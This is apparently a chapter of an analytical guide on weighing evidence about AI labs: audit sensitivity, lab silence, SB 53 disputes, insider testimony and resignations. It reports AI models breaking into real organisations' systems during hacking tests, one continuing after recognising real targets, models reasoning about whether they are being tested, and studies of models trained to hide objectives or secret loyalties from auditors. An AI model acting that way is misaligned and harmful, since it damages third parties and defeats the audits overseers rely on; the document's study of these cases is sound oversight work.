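Repeating a weak test helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of finding the flaw. Ten independent clean results at 10% sensitivity would have a combined ratio of 0.43. But if the flaw appears only in response to a trigger that no auditor thinks of, the tenth test will miss it for the same reason as the first.

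Sensitivity can be very low even when the auditor knows what to look for. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests in July 2026 and found six in which its model Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. An auditor who read the transcripts from 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance.

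### Experiments with planted flaws

The only way to know an audit's sensitivity is to try it on models with known flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to seek high scores from its reward model. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges.

They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just the 47 exploits. They also trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

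Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model itself and its training data, and all three discovered the aim after finding the documents about the quirks. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not discover it.

Four teams are too few for a reliable estimate. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 37%, and one failure is very weak evidence. Adding two imaginary cases to each group, as in the earlier examples, gives a sensitivity of 80% with full access and 33% without. If both kinds of audit had a false-alarm rate of 2%, a clean report would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20 from a team with full access and 0.68 from a black-box team.

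The contest may also have exaggerated the difference. The documents described the quirks openly, so a team with the training data had something obvious to find, whereas a real flaw might come from many small influences. The teams also varied in size and experience. The fastest of the three successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which pick out recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the training data would have worked too. Having the data, which outsiders rarely do, mattered more than using a sophisticated method.

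*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), a later study of a different kind of flaw, reports even less encouraging results. It tested five black-box techniques on models with a hidden loyalty to a politician. The techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time when the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured and at most 17% of the time when the auditor did, with no false alarms on untrained models. A clean result therefore has a ratio of 0.83 at 17% sensitivity and 1 at 0%, where the auditor learns nothing from it.

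A clean result is worth even less if the model can recognise a test and behaves well only during tests. Models released in 2026 do reason about whether their surroundings are real. In three incidents that Anthropic found, one Claude model recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped, though Anthropic warned against seeing a trend in so few incidents. OpenAI seems to treat some awareness of tests as ordinary. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives a model that can understand it is being evaluated if prompted as its example of the lowest of three levels of loss-of-control risk. A sensitivity figure from one generation of models may therefore be too high for the next.

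An auditor who reports a clean result should say what the test would have caught, because "we found nothing" could describe either the first or the last row of the table.

### When silence counts against a lab

An outsider can weigh a lab's silence the same way as a clean test. Suppose a reporter asks a lab whether it secretly replaced a model. If innocent labs answer such questions 90% of the time and guilty ones 50% of the time, silence is 5 times as likely from a guilty lab as from an innocent one (0.50/0.10). But if lawyers tell nearly every company to say nothing, so that innocent labs answer 10% of the time and guilty ones 5%, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

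Silence counts against a lab only if an innocent lab would probably have spoken. An innocent lab is more likely to speak if it had promised to publish the information, or if someone asked it a direct question that it could easily answer.

How much an omission means also depends on what the lab usually publishes. Suppose a lab published the same sabotage test for each of its last five models but left it out for the sixth. Adding one imaginary publication and one imaginary omission to its record puts the chance of an innocent omission at (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 14%. If a lab with a bad result would leave the test out 60% of the time, the omission is about 4 times as likely with a bad result as without one. If the lab had never published the test, this ratio would be close to 1.

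A lab may have done the work even when the document reporting it is missing. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* includes an example from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracked the Seoul commitments. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, without publishing a new risk evaluation. Google had promised in its safety framework to run evaluations after a material increase in performance, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

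When the Midas Project asked about this, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing supports this, but the jump in score is weaker evidence, because the same model can score higher in a mode that reasons for longer. Outsiders also can't tell from the missing document whether Google skipped the tests or ran them and kept the results private.

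Missing explanations cause a similar problem when a lab rewrites its policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that without a change log, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. In its May framework, OpenAI promised to publish a change log with reasons within 30 days of any material update. A material update with no entry after 30 days would therefore be a better clue at OpenAI than at a company that hadn't promised one.

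### The Irregular incidents

A series of accidents in 2026 showed that a lab can be silent about something that happened. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Models from four labs then broke into real systems, in some cases because the fictional company shared its name with a real one.

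Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own records, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face in a separate case. OpenAI learned of its Irregular incident from the testing company (OpenAI, 2026), and so did Meta, according to *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported Google's case, in which Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July.

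| Lab | When and how it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own review on 23–24 July; told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it, apparently in late July | By 6 August |
| Google | Irregular apparently told it in late July | 18 September |

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed all four cases came from the same issue. Google's public confirmation came about seven weeks after the notifications, while OpenAI had taken six days.

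With hindsight, we can estimate how strong Google's silence was as evidence at the end of August. Of the four labs with an incident, only Google was still silent. If we add two imaginary labs, one silent and one not, the chance that a lab with an incident would be silent is (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 33%. A lab with no incident had little reason to announce that nothing had happened, so perhaps 90% of such labs would have been silent. The likelihood ratio is then 33% / 90%, or 0.37, so the silence should have lowered a 50% suspicion that Google had an incident to 27%, even though the suspicion was correct.

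The true ratio is probably closer to 1, because a lab that never discloses an incident isn't counted. Detected frauds are a poor measure of all fraud for the same reason. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that the lack of similar disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean that nothing had happened there. Within two months, both Meta and Google had confirmed incidents.

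Irregular's silence was more informative than Google's because a reporter had asked it a direct question. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked on or before 7 August whether any other clients were affected, and the company replied that its investigation was continuing and it couldn't go into details. If it had known of no other cases, it could have said so and ended the speculation, but a careful company might have waited for the investigation to finish. If we assume a 95% chance that Irregular would refuse to answer if there were other cases and a 40% chance if there were none, its refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. That is enough to justify asking its other clients but far too little to accuse any of them.

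Irregular also said there were "no current open issues". Martin noted that this could mean either that it had fixed the misconfiguration or that no more incidents were waiting to come out. The first reading fits Irregular's September statement that it had fixed all known issues weeks earlier. Because "no current open issues" could be true in that sense even if more incidents were waiting to come out, it is weak evidence that there were none.

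A lab may also be silent because it doesn't know. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the misconfiguration until late July. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions either. Silence in May or June was therefore not a sign of concealment. If Irregular's account is right, Google knew by August, but we don't know whether it was hiding the incidents or still investigating them. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the testing.

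### California's SB 53

No law seems to have required any of the four labs to tell the public. The closest law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and covers AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. They generally have 15 days to tell the state about an incident that causes injury or damage, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026).

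According to KQED, the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety tests like the one OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The absence of a public incident report is therefore about equally likely whether or not an incident occurred (a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1).

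SB 53 makes other kinds of silence more informative. It requires the same companies to publish a safety framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Each company chooses its own rules but must follow them and may not make misleading statements about its compliance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

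An innocent company would normally publish the documents its framework promises, so a missing document can be good evidence of a breach. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the company promised, which became the main difficulty in both of the Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. In the safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on the most severe risks. It did so without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

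The Midas Project alleged that the framework required OpenAI to protect such a model against misalignment (here, behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities). It said that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards, thereby breaking SB 53.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

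The Midas Project replied that these tests couldn't prove the point, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But the two sides mostly disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. We can write the probability of a breach as

P(breach) = P(Midas reading is right) + P(OpenAI reading is right) × P(model had long-range autonomy)

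Suppose the Midas Project's reading has a 70% chance of being right, and the model had a 20% chance of having long-range autonomy. The probability of a breach is then 70% + 30% × 20%, or 76%. Perfect tests showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy would lower this only to 70%. A ruling that OpenAI had read its own framework correctly would lower it from 76% to 20%. Someone trying to settle the dispute should therefore spend more time studying the framework's wording than testing the model.

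Several outsiders thought the text was clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, wrote that it didn't look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. These opinions are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because people who agreed with OpenAI had little reason to comment and Gallagher writes for the group that made the accusation.

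*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This gives the Midas Project some support from a source that was not about GPT-5.3-Codex. But the description is a one-line summary, which could easily omit a condition about autonomy.

OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the safety report released with the model. According to Gallagher, the report also acknowledged that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard, so OpenAI had evidently noticed the problem before release. We still can't tell when it adopted the narrower reading, because it might have published the same explanation whether it had always meant this or had settled on the reading because the safeguards were inconvenient. Drafts of the framework from before the model existed could show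 which happened, but outsiders can't see them.

### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and designated as the framework that SB 53 requires. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and uses "risk tiers" from 1 to 3 for how dangerous a model's abilities are.

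In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The omission itself is not in doubt, because anyone can check the safety reports, which OpenAI calls system cards.

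OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices fitted the legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. Neither statement explains why the tiers were missing.

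An assessment under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* might not cover the questions in the newer framework. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The two also set different thresholds for harm. The version of the *Preparedness Framework* at issue in February defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk could exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths and still be far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold.

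But the newer framework may not promise to publish the tiers. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", records the results of its assessments in a model report, and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. It describes the tiers for loss of control as mostly exploratory, except for risks from AI self-improvement, and gives no separate tiers for manipulation. But it also says that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, which is hard to do without assigning tiers.

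The system cards may omit the tiers because OpenAI didn't do the assessments, recorded the tiers elsewhere, decided that tiers were not practicable, or decided that its existing assessments were enough. Suppose a company that skipped the assessments would certainly leave the tiers out, while one that did them would leave the tiers out of all three system cards 30% of the time. The three omissions together would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3 for the claim that OpenAI skipped the assessments. Multiplying by 3 for each model would be wrong, because a single decision about what goes into system cards could explain all three omissions.

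The legal effect is a separate question, which the system cards can't settle. Even if OpenAI did every assessment, a regulator might find that it had promised to publish the tiers. If it did none, OpenAI could argue that the words "where appropriate and practicable" allowed this.

The only public response from a regulator seems to be one that Nolan obtained in February from the California Attorney General's office, which said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. If the office gives this answer in every case, outsiders can't learn anything about a particular case from it. The lack of a public penalty is also weak evidence that OpenAI complied, because investigations can be slow. New York's regulator, for example, took more than a year to publish its findings on the Apple Card. An official with the power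 to demand documents could ask OpenAI for its model reports and find out whether the tier assessments exist, whereas the Midas Project can only ask OpenAI to say whether they do.

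## Accounts from insiders, leaks and resignations

Employees and contractors can often see records that a lab withholds from outsiders. When one of them makes an allegation, an outsider has to judge the witness as well as the lab, because even a damning report may be false, whether the witness is lying or mistaken.

### The likelihood ratio of a witness

Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, keeps an event, E, separate from a witness's report of it, E*. A witness has a hit probability, h, of making the report if the event happened, and a false-positive probability, f, of making it if the event did not happen. For an accusation A, the likelihood ratio of the report is

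L = ( P(E | A) × (h − f) + f ) / ( P(E | not A) × (h − f) + f )

Suppose someone accuses a lab of deliberately leaving a failed safety test out of its published report, and an employee says the internal files contained a failed result. A lab that hid a failed test must have had one, so P(E | A) is 100%. Honest labs sometimes have one too, perhaps because the test was faulty, so let P(E | not A) be 10%. If the employee were certain to be right, the ratio would be 10.

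Real employees can be wrong, and h and f depend on their opportunity to observe, their accuracy and their honesty. Imagine an 80% chance that this employee could see the files. An employee who could see them would recognise a failed result 90% of the time and mistake a pass for a failure 5% of the time. There is also a 5% chance that the employee is dishonest and would make the allegation whether or not it was true, while an honest employee who saw nothing would say nothing. Then

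h = 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 73%

f = 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 8.8%

and the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 4.8. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Witness | h | f | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 73% | 8.8% | 4.8 |
| Certainly honest | 72% | 4% | 6.7 |
| 20% chance of dishonesty | 78% | 23% | 2.7 |
| 40% chance of access to the files | 39% | 6.9% | 3.9 |
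| No access to the files | 5% | 5% | 1 |

Halving the employee's opportunity to observe weakens their testimony less than raising the chance that they are dishonest from 5% to 20%. The false-positive probability matters most, because a witness who often misses things but never invents them is still very convincing when they report something.

It also limits how strong any testimony can be. If honest labs never had failed results, the event itself would have an infinite ratio, but the employee's report of it would have a ratio of only h/f, or 8.3. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, stresses that beliefs should depend on how a fact was acquired as well as on the fact, and illustrates this with a game that uses two types of box. One type holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black ones. Drawing a white ball favours the first type by a factor of 13.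 If we only hear about the draw, from someone who reports colours correctly 95% of the time, the factor is about 8.

#### Evidence about the witness

Nobody has statistics on how often a particular employee is right, so an investigator has to estimate h and f from what they can learn about that person. Schum calls such information ancillary evidence, meaning evidence about other evidence. He and the statistician Jay Kadane analysed 395 items of evidence from the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for a murder during a robbery. They classed 231 of these items as ancillary.

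One prosecution witness, Pelser, said he had seen Sacco at the scene from a factory window. A co-worker testified that when the shots began, several workers, including Pelser, dived under a workbench. Pelser's location is not direct evidence of who fired the shots, but he could not have seen Sacco from under a bench. That would put him in the last row of the table.

For a lab employee, the equivalent questions are which team they worked on, whether they were there at the time, and whether they saw the file or only heard about it. A reporter can check some of the answers without the lab's help.

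A second witness to the same event adds less than we might expect. Another prosecution witness, Wade, saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. Schum points out that if we already believed Pelser completely, Wade's testimony would add nothing, because we would already accept that someone who looked like Sacco was there. In the safety-test example, a second employee with the same h and f who independently reports the failed result raises the combined ratio from 4.8 to 8.9. Multiplying 4.8 by itself would give 23, which is impossible, because the ratio would be only 10 even if the investigator were certain of the failed result. To get above 10, the investigator needs evidence about why the lab left the result out.

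### Hearsay

In hearsay, the person making the report is repeating someone else's account. Each retelling has its own hit and false-positive probabilities. Suppose that a colleague who hears the employee's story repeats it correctly 90% of the time, and that a colleague who doesn't hear it has a 5% chance of telling the same story anyway, after misunderstanding some other remark. The new hit probability is

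h after one retelling = 0.90 × h + 0.05 × (1 − h)

and the same formula applies to f. Repeating the calculation gives these results for an accusation that started at 10%.

| Who is speaking | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 4.8 | 35% |
| A colleague who heard it from the employee | 3.8 | 29% |
| A friend of the colleague | 3.1 | 25% |
| A reporter's source who heard it from the friend | 2.6 | 22% |

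The likelihood ratio moves towards 1 as errors accumulate. Retelling also tends to remove the qualifications a listener needs to judge the story, so "I saw a draft with a failed test in it" may become "they faked the safety report". An investigator who traces the story back to the employee recovers the strength the evidence lost in retelling.

A leaked document avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it may be a forgery, a draft that nobody adopted or one page of a longer exchange. Missing context is hard to detect, since a leaker can mislead by choosing which genuine pages to send.

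### What a resignation shows

People leave AI labs because they fear the technology, want more money, have lost an internal argument or dislike their manager. A resignation by itself is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. A lab with 100 safety staff and a normal turnover of 15% a year will lose about 15 of them annually even if nothing is wrong. Someone will almost certainly quit whether the lab is careful or reckless, so the news that someone has quit has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

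A public explanation is rarer and can be much more useful if it includes claims that the person was in a position to know and that somebody else could check.

#### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that both were "gambling with our lives".

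According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere. He still held shares in OpenAI, which might have been a motive to attack Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI just as strongly. None of this shows whether his claims were accurate or how much he had been able to see.

Coxon did not report any specific wrongdoing, though Axios called him a whistleblower. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future. Suppose a pretraining researcher had a 20% chance of noticing a problem within four months if Anthropic had already seriously compromised safety, and a 2% chance of mistakenly seeing one if it had not. His not having seen one would then have a likelihood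 ratio of 0.80/0.98, or 0.82, which makes his testimony slight evidence against the accusation that Anthropic had already done so.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the labs' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure but did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone. In a later question-and-answer session, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), he said that Anthropic had largely provoked the race to build self-improving AI, and that its leaders did not believe negotiation with the American and Chinese governments could work. He added that Anthropic's push had forced OpenAI to drop projects such as its video generator, Sora. Outsiders can easily check whether a project ended, but the reason would be in OpenAI's internal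 records.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but individual staff at Anthropic did reply. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct, personally put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

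These replies are strong evidence that senior people at Anthropic believe the technology is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it is, since insiders can't observe the future either. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is especially useful, because Hubinger would know and the admission is embarrassing. A frightening statement from a lab is not always against its interests, however. The Associated Press notes that sceptics think such warnings help AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful. Amodei and Coxon disagreed mainly about strategy, and no leaked document could settle that argument. Amodei had told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology.

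#### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI less than a month later and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches. Few people could have been better placed to see whether OpenAI left enough time for safety work before a release.

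Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care. Robinson wanted AI labs to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent a single human mistake from causing a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of the essay, including Robinson's argument that finding and fixing problems after release "guarantees periodic failures".

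The Hugging Face breach, one of Robinson's examples, was already public, so the essay adds an experienced insider's interpretation of it. The complaint about culture is harder to test. A reporter could make it more specific by asking Robinson which launches went ahead before testers had finished, how many days the testers had, and who decided not to wait. OpenAI could then confirm or deny each answer, and another former employee could contradict it.

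OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. A company would probably say this whether or not Robinson was right, and none of it contradicts the claim that past launches were rushed. That same week, according to Constantin, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. This is modest evidence against the idea that nothing could slow the company down, though public pressure after the summer's incidents may have made it more cautious.

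Robinson's resignation also followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing former colleagues as smart people who work hard and "try to make good choices", which does not sound like someone with a personal grudge.

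### When former staff can't speak

Dozens of people may leave a lab without complaining because they signed agreements not to criticise the company, so their silence does not necessarily mean that they saw nothing wrong.

Suppose ten people have left a lab, and all of them would have known about any serious misconduct. If they are free to talk, suppose each has a 40% chance of alleging misconduct if it happened and a 2% chance if it didn't. One person's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.98, or 0.61, and ten independent silences have a ratio of 0.007, which would cut a 50% suspicion to less than 1%. If an agreement restricting what they can say reduces the chance of a true allegation to 5% and of a false one to almost zero, each silence has a ratio of about 0.95, and ten of them would cut the same suspicion only to 37%.

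Labs can stop staff from speaking, which makes staff silence almost useless as evidence, even in a lab's favour. A law that protects private reports only partly fixes this. California's SB 53, for example, bars AI developers from stopping certain safety staff from telling the authorities about catastrophic dangers, but the public may never hear what they reported.

#### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

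In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also prohibited them from acknowledging that it existed, and employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Since equity was a large part of pay at OpenAI, those shares could be most of what a person owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, said refusing had put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk.

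Kokotajlo was a very good witness. OpenAI had given him the documents, so he could read the terms himself, and the wording of a contract is hard to misremember badly. He also expected refusing to sign to cost him a fortune. Other former employees could have contradicted him by producing a different contract.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, replied within a day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so, said it should never have been there, and denied having known about it. Vox then published leaked documents, including 2023 company papers that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

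The admission, the documents and the release all confirmed the accusation that the terms existed. The documents are much weaker evidence that Altman knew about the terms. A chief executive who knew would almost certainly have signed the papers, but one who didn't might well have signed them too, since chief executives sign many long legal documents without reading every clause. If the chance of signing without knowing is 60%, the signature has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. There also seems to be no evidence that OpenAI ever carried out the threat, although a threat alone can keep people quiet.

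Before May 2024, the lack of criticism from most former OpenAI staff looked like mild evidence that they were satisfied. The case showed that their silence was very weak evidence of that. Silence since the release is somewhat more informative, but former staff still have to protect trade secrets, and those who own shares still have a reason to avoid harming the company.

### FrontierMath

Other insiders work for a lab's suppliers. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to test AI models on questions they could not have seen before. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while no earlier model had scored more than about 2%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper that OpenAI had supported the project.

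In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch using the name Meemi wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had confirmed that they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to the problems. Hong's account was hearsay, but it came directly from six people who knew what Epoch had told them.

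Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, conceded that the organisation should have been more open. A contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch had strong reason to deny this if it could, so its admission settled that the undisclosed funding and the access were real.

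Many readers went further and concluded that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI's access made this possible, and the jump from 2% to 25% looked suspicious. But a large improvement in reasoning would produce the same jump, and OpenAI might have wanted the problems only to measure its progress. No insider claimed to have seen anyone train on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

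Epoch planned to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, which made a direct test possible. Suppose a model scores 25% on 250 problems that OpenAI could have trained on. If it was not trained on the answers, it should also score about 25% on the 50 held-back problems, and random variation would produce a gap of 11 points or more only 5% of the time. If training on the answers had raised the first score from 10% to 25%, a gap that large would appear about 78% of the time. The likelihood ratio for training on the answers would therefore be about 16 if the gap appeared and about 0.23 if it didn't. Fifty problems are enough to detect a large boost from such training, but a small one could easily go undetected.

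The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This revived the accusation, but the low score is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. Memorised solutions should have helped in Epoch's test too, because OpenAI had access to most of those problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from using more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The accusation was right that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

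### Pangu and Qwen

The accusation against Huawei, mentioned earlier for its correlation of 0.927, also came with an insider's account. On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its newly released model, Pangu Pro MoE, by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying that it had not built the model by further training another company's model and that it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used.

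A day later, someone who claimed to work on Pangu at the lab posted a long account online. They accused another team at Huawei of repackaging other companies' models, including an older version of Qwen that had supposedly become a Pangu model with 135 billion parameters. They also repeated the allegation about Pangu Pro MoE.

Readers can't assess an anonymous author the way they can assess Kokotajlo or Robinson. The post described internal rivalries and the difficulty of training on Huawei's own chips, which makes it more likely that the author really worked there. But an employee could get those details right and still be wrong about copying. The author also belonged to a rival team, and so had a motive to exaggerate, and attributed some of the most damaging claims to colleagues.

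Anonymity also brings back the problem of searching widely, because many people could have written the post. Suppose 2,000 people knew enough to write a convincing one, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing one while the story was in the news. The chance of at least one invented post would be 18%. If a true accusation had a 50% chance of bringing a real insider forward, such a post would have a likelihood ratio of about 3. An anonymous post about Meta's Llama 4, discussed in the section on combining clues, has the same weakness. If the author privately proved their identity to a reporter, the investigator could go back to judging one person's access, accuracy and honesty.

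The post's most specific allegations are also the hardest to check. Outsiders could examine the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei had published, but not those of the 135-billion-parameter model. The similarity score for Pangu Pro MoE is disputed, because Huawei's defenders reported that the same method gave scores above 0.8 for pairs of models that nobody suspected of copying. Readers also found Alibaba's copyright notices in Huawei's published code. The notices show that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, which the licence allowed, but they provide little evidence about the weights.

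The dispute seems unresolved. There has apparently been no admission, no official finding and no independent inspection of Huawei's training records, and the author's identity is not public. Huawei's denial, like Anthropic's in the Claude Code dispute, is weak evidence. Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints within a day of the accusation against Solar Open, and Huawei does not appear to have done the same. That counts slightly against Huawei, but a company under American sanctions has more reason than a start-up in a government contest to keep its chip and training details private. An independent examiner could probably settle the question by running early checkpoints to see whether the model performed badly at first, as one trained from scratch should.

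## Inferring computing power and sites from physical traces

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can photograph, measure or look up much of this without the lab's permission. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

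The table lists the main traces and what each one leaves an investigator to infer.

| Trace | What it shows | What the investigator must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips a buyer received | Where the chips are and whether they are running |
| Buildings in satellite images | Size, location and date of construction | That the building is a data centre, and whose |
| Power lines and substations | The most power the site can take from the grid | How much it uses |
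| Cooling equipment | The most heat the site can remove | How many chips produce that heat |
| Permits | What a company asked to install and a regulator allowed | What the company installed and ran |
| Heat in thermal images | Which machines were hot when the camera passed | How long they had been running, and why |

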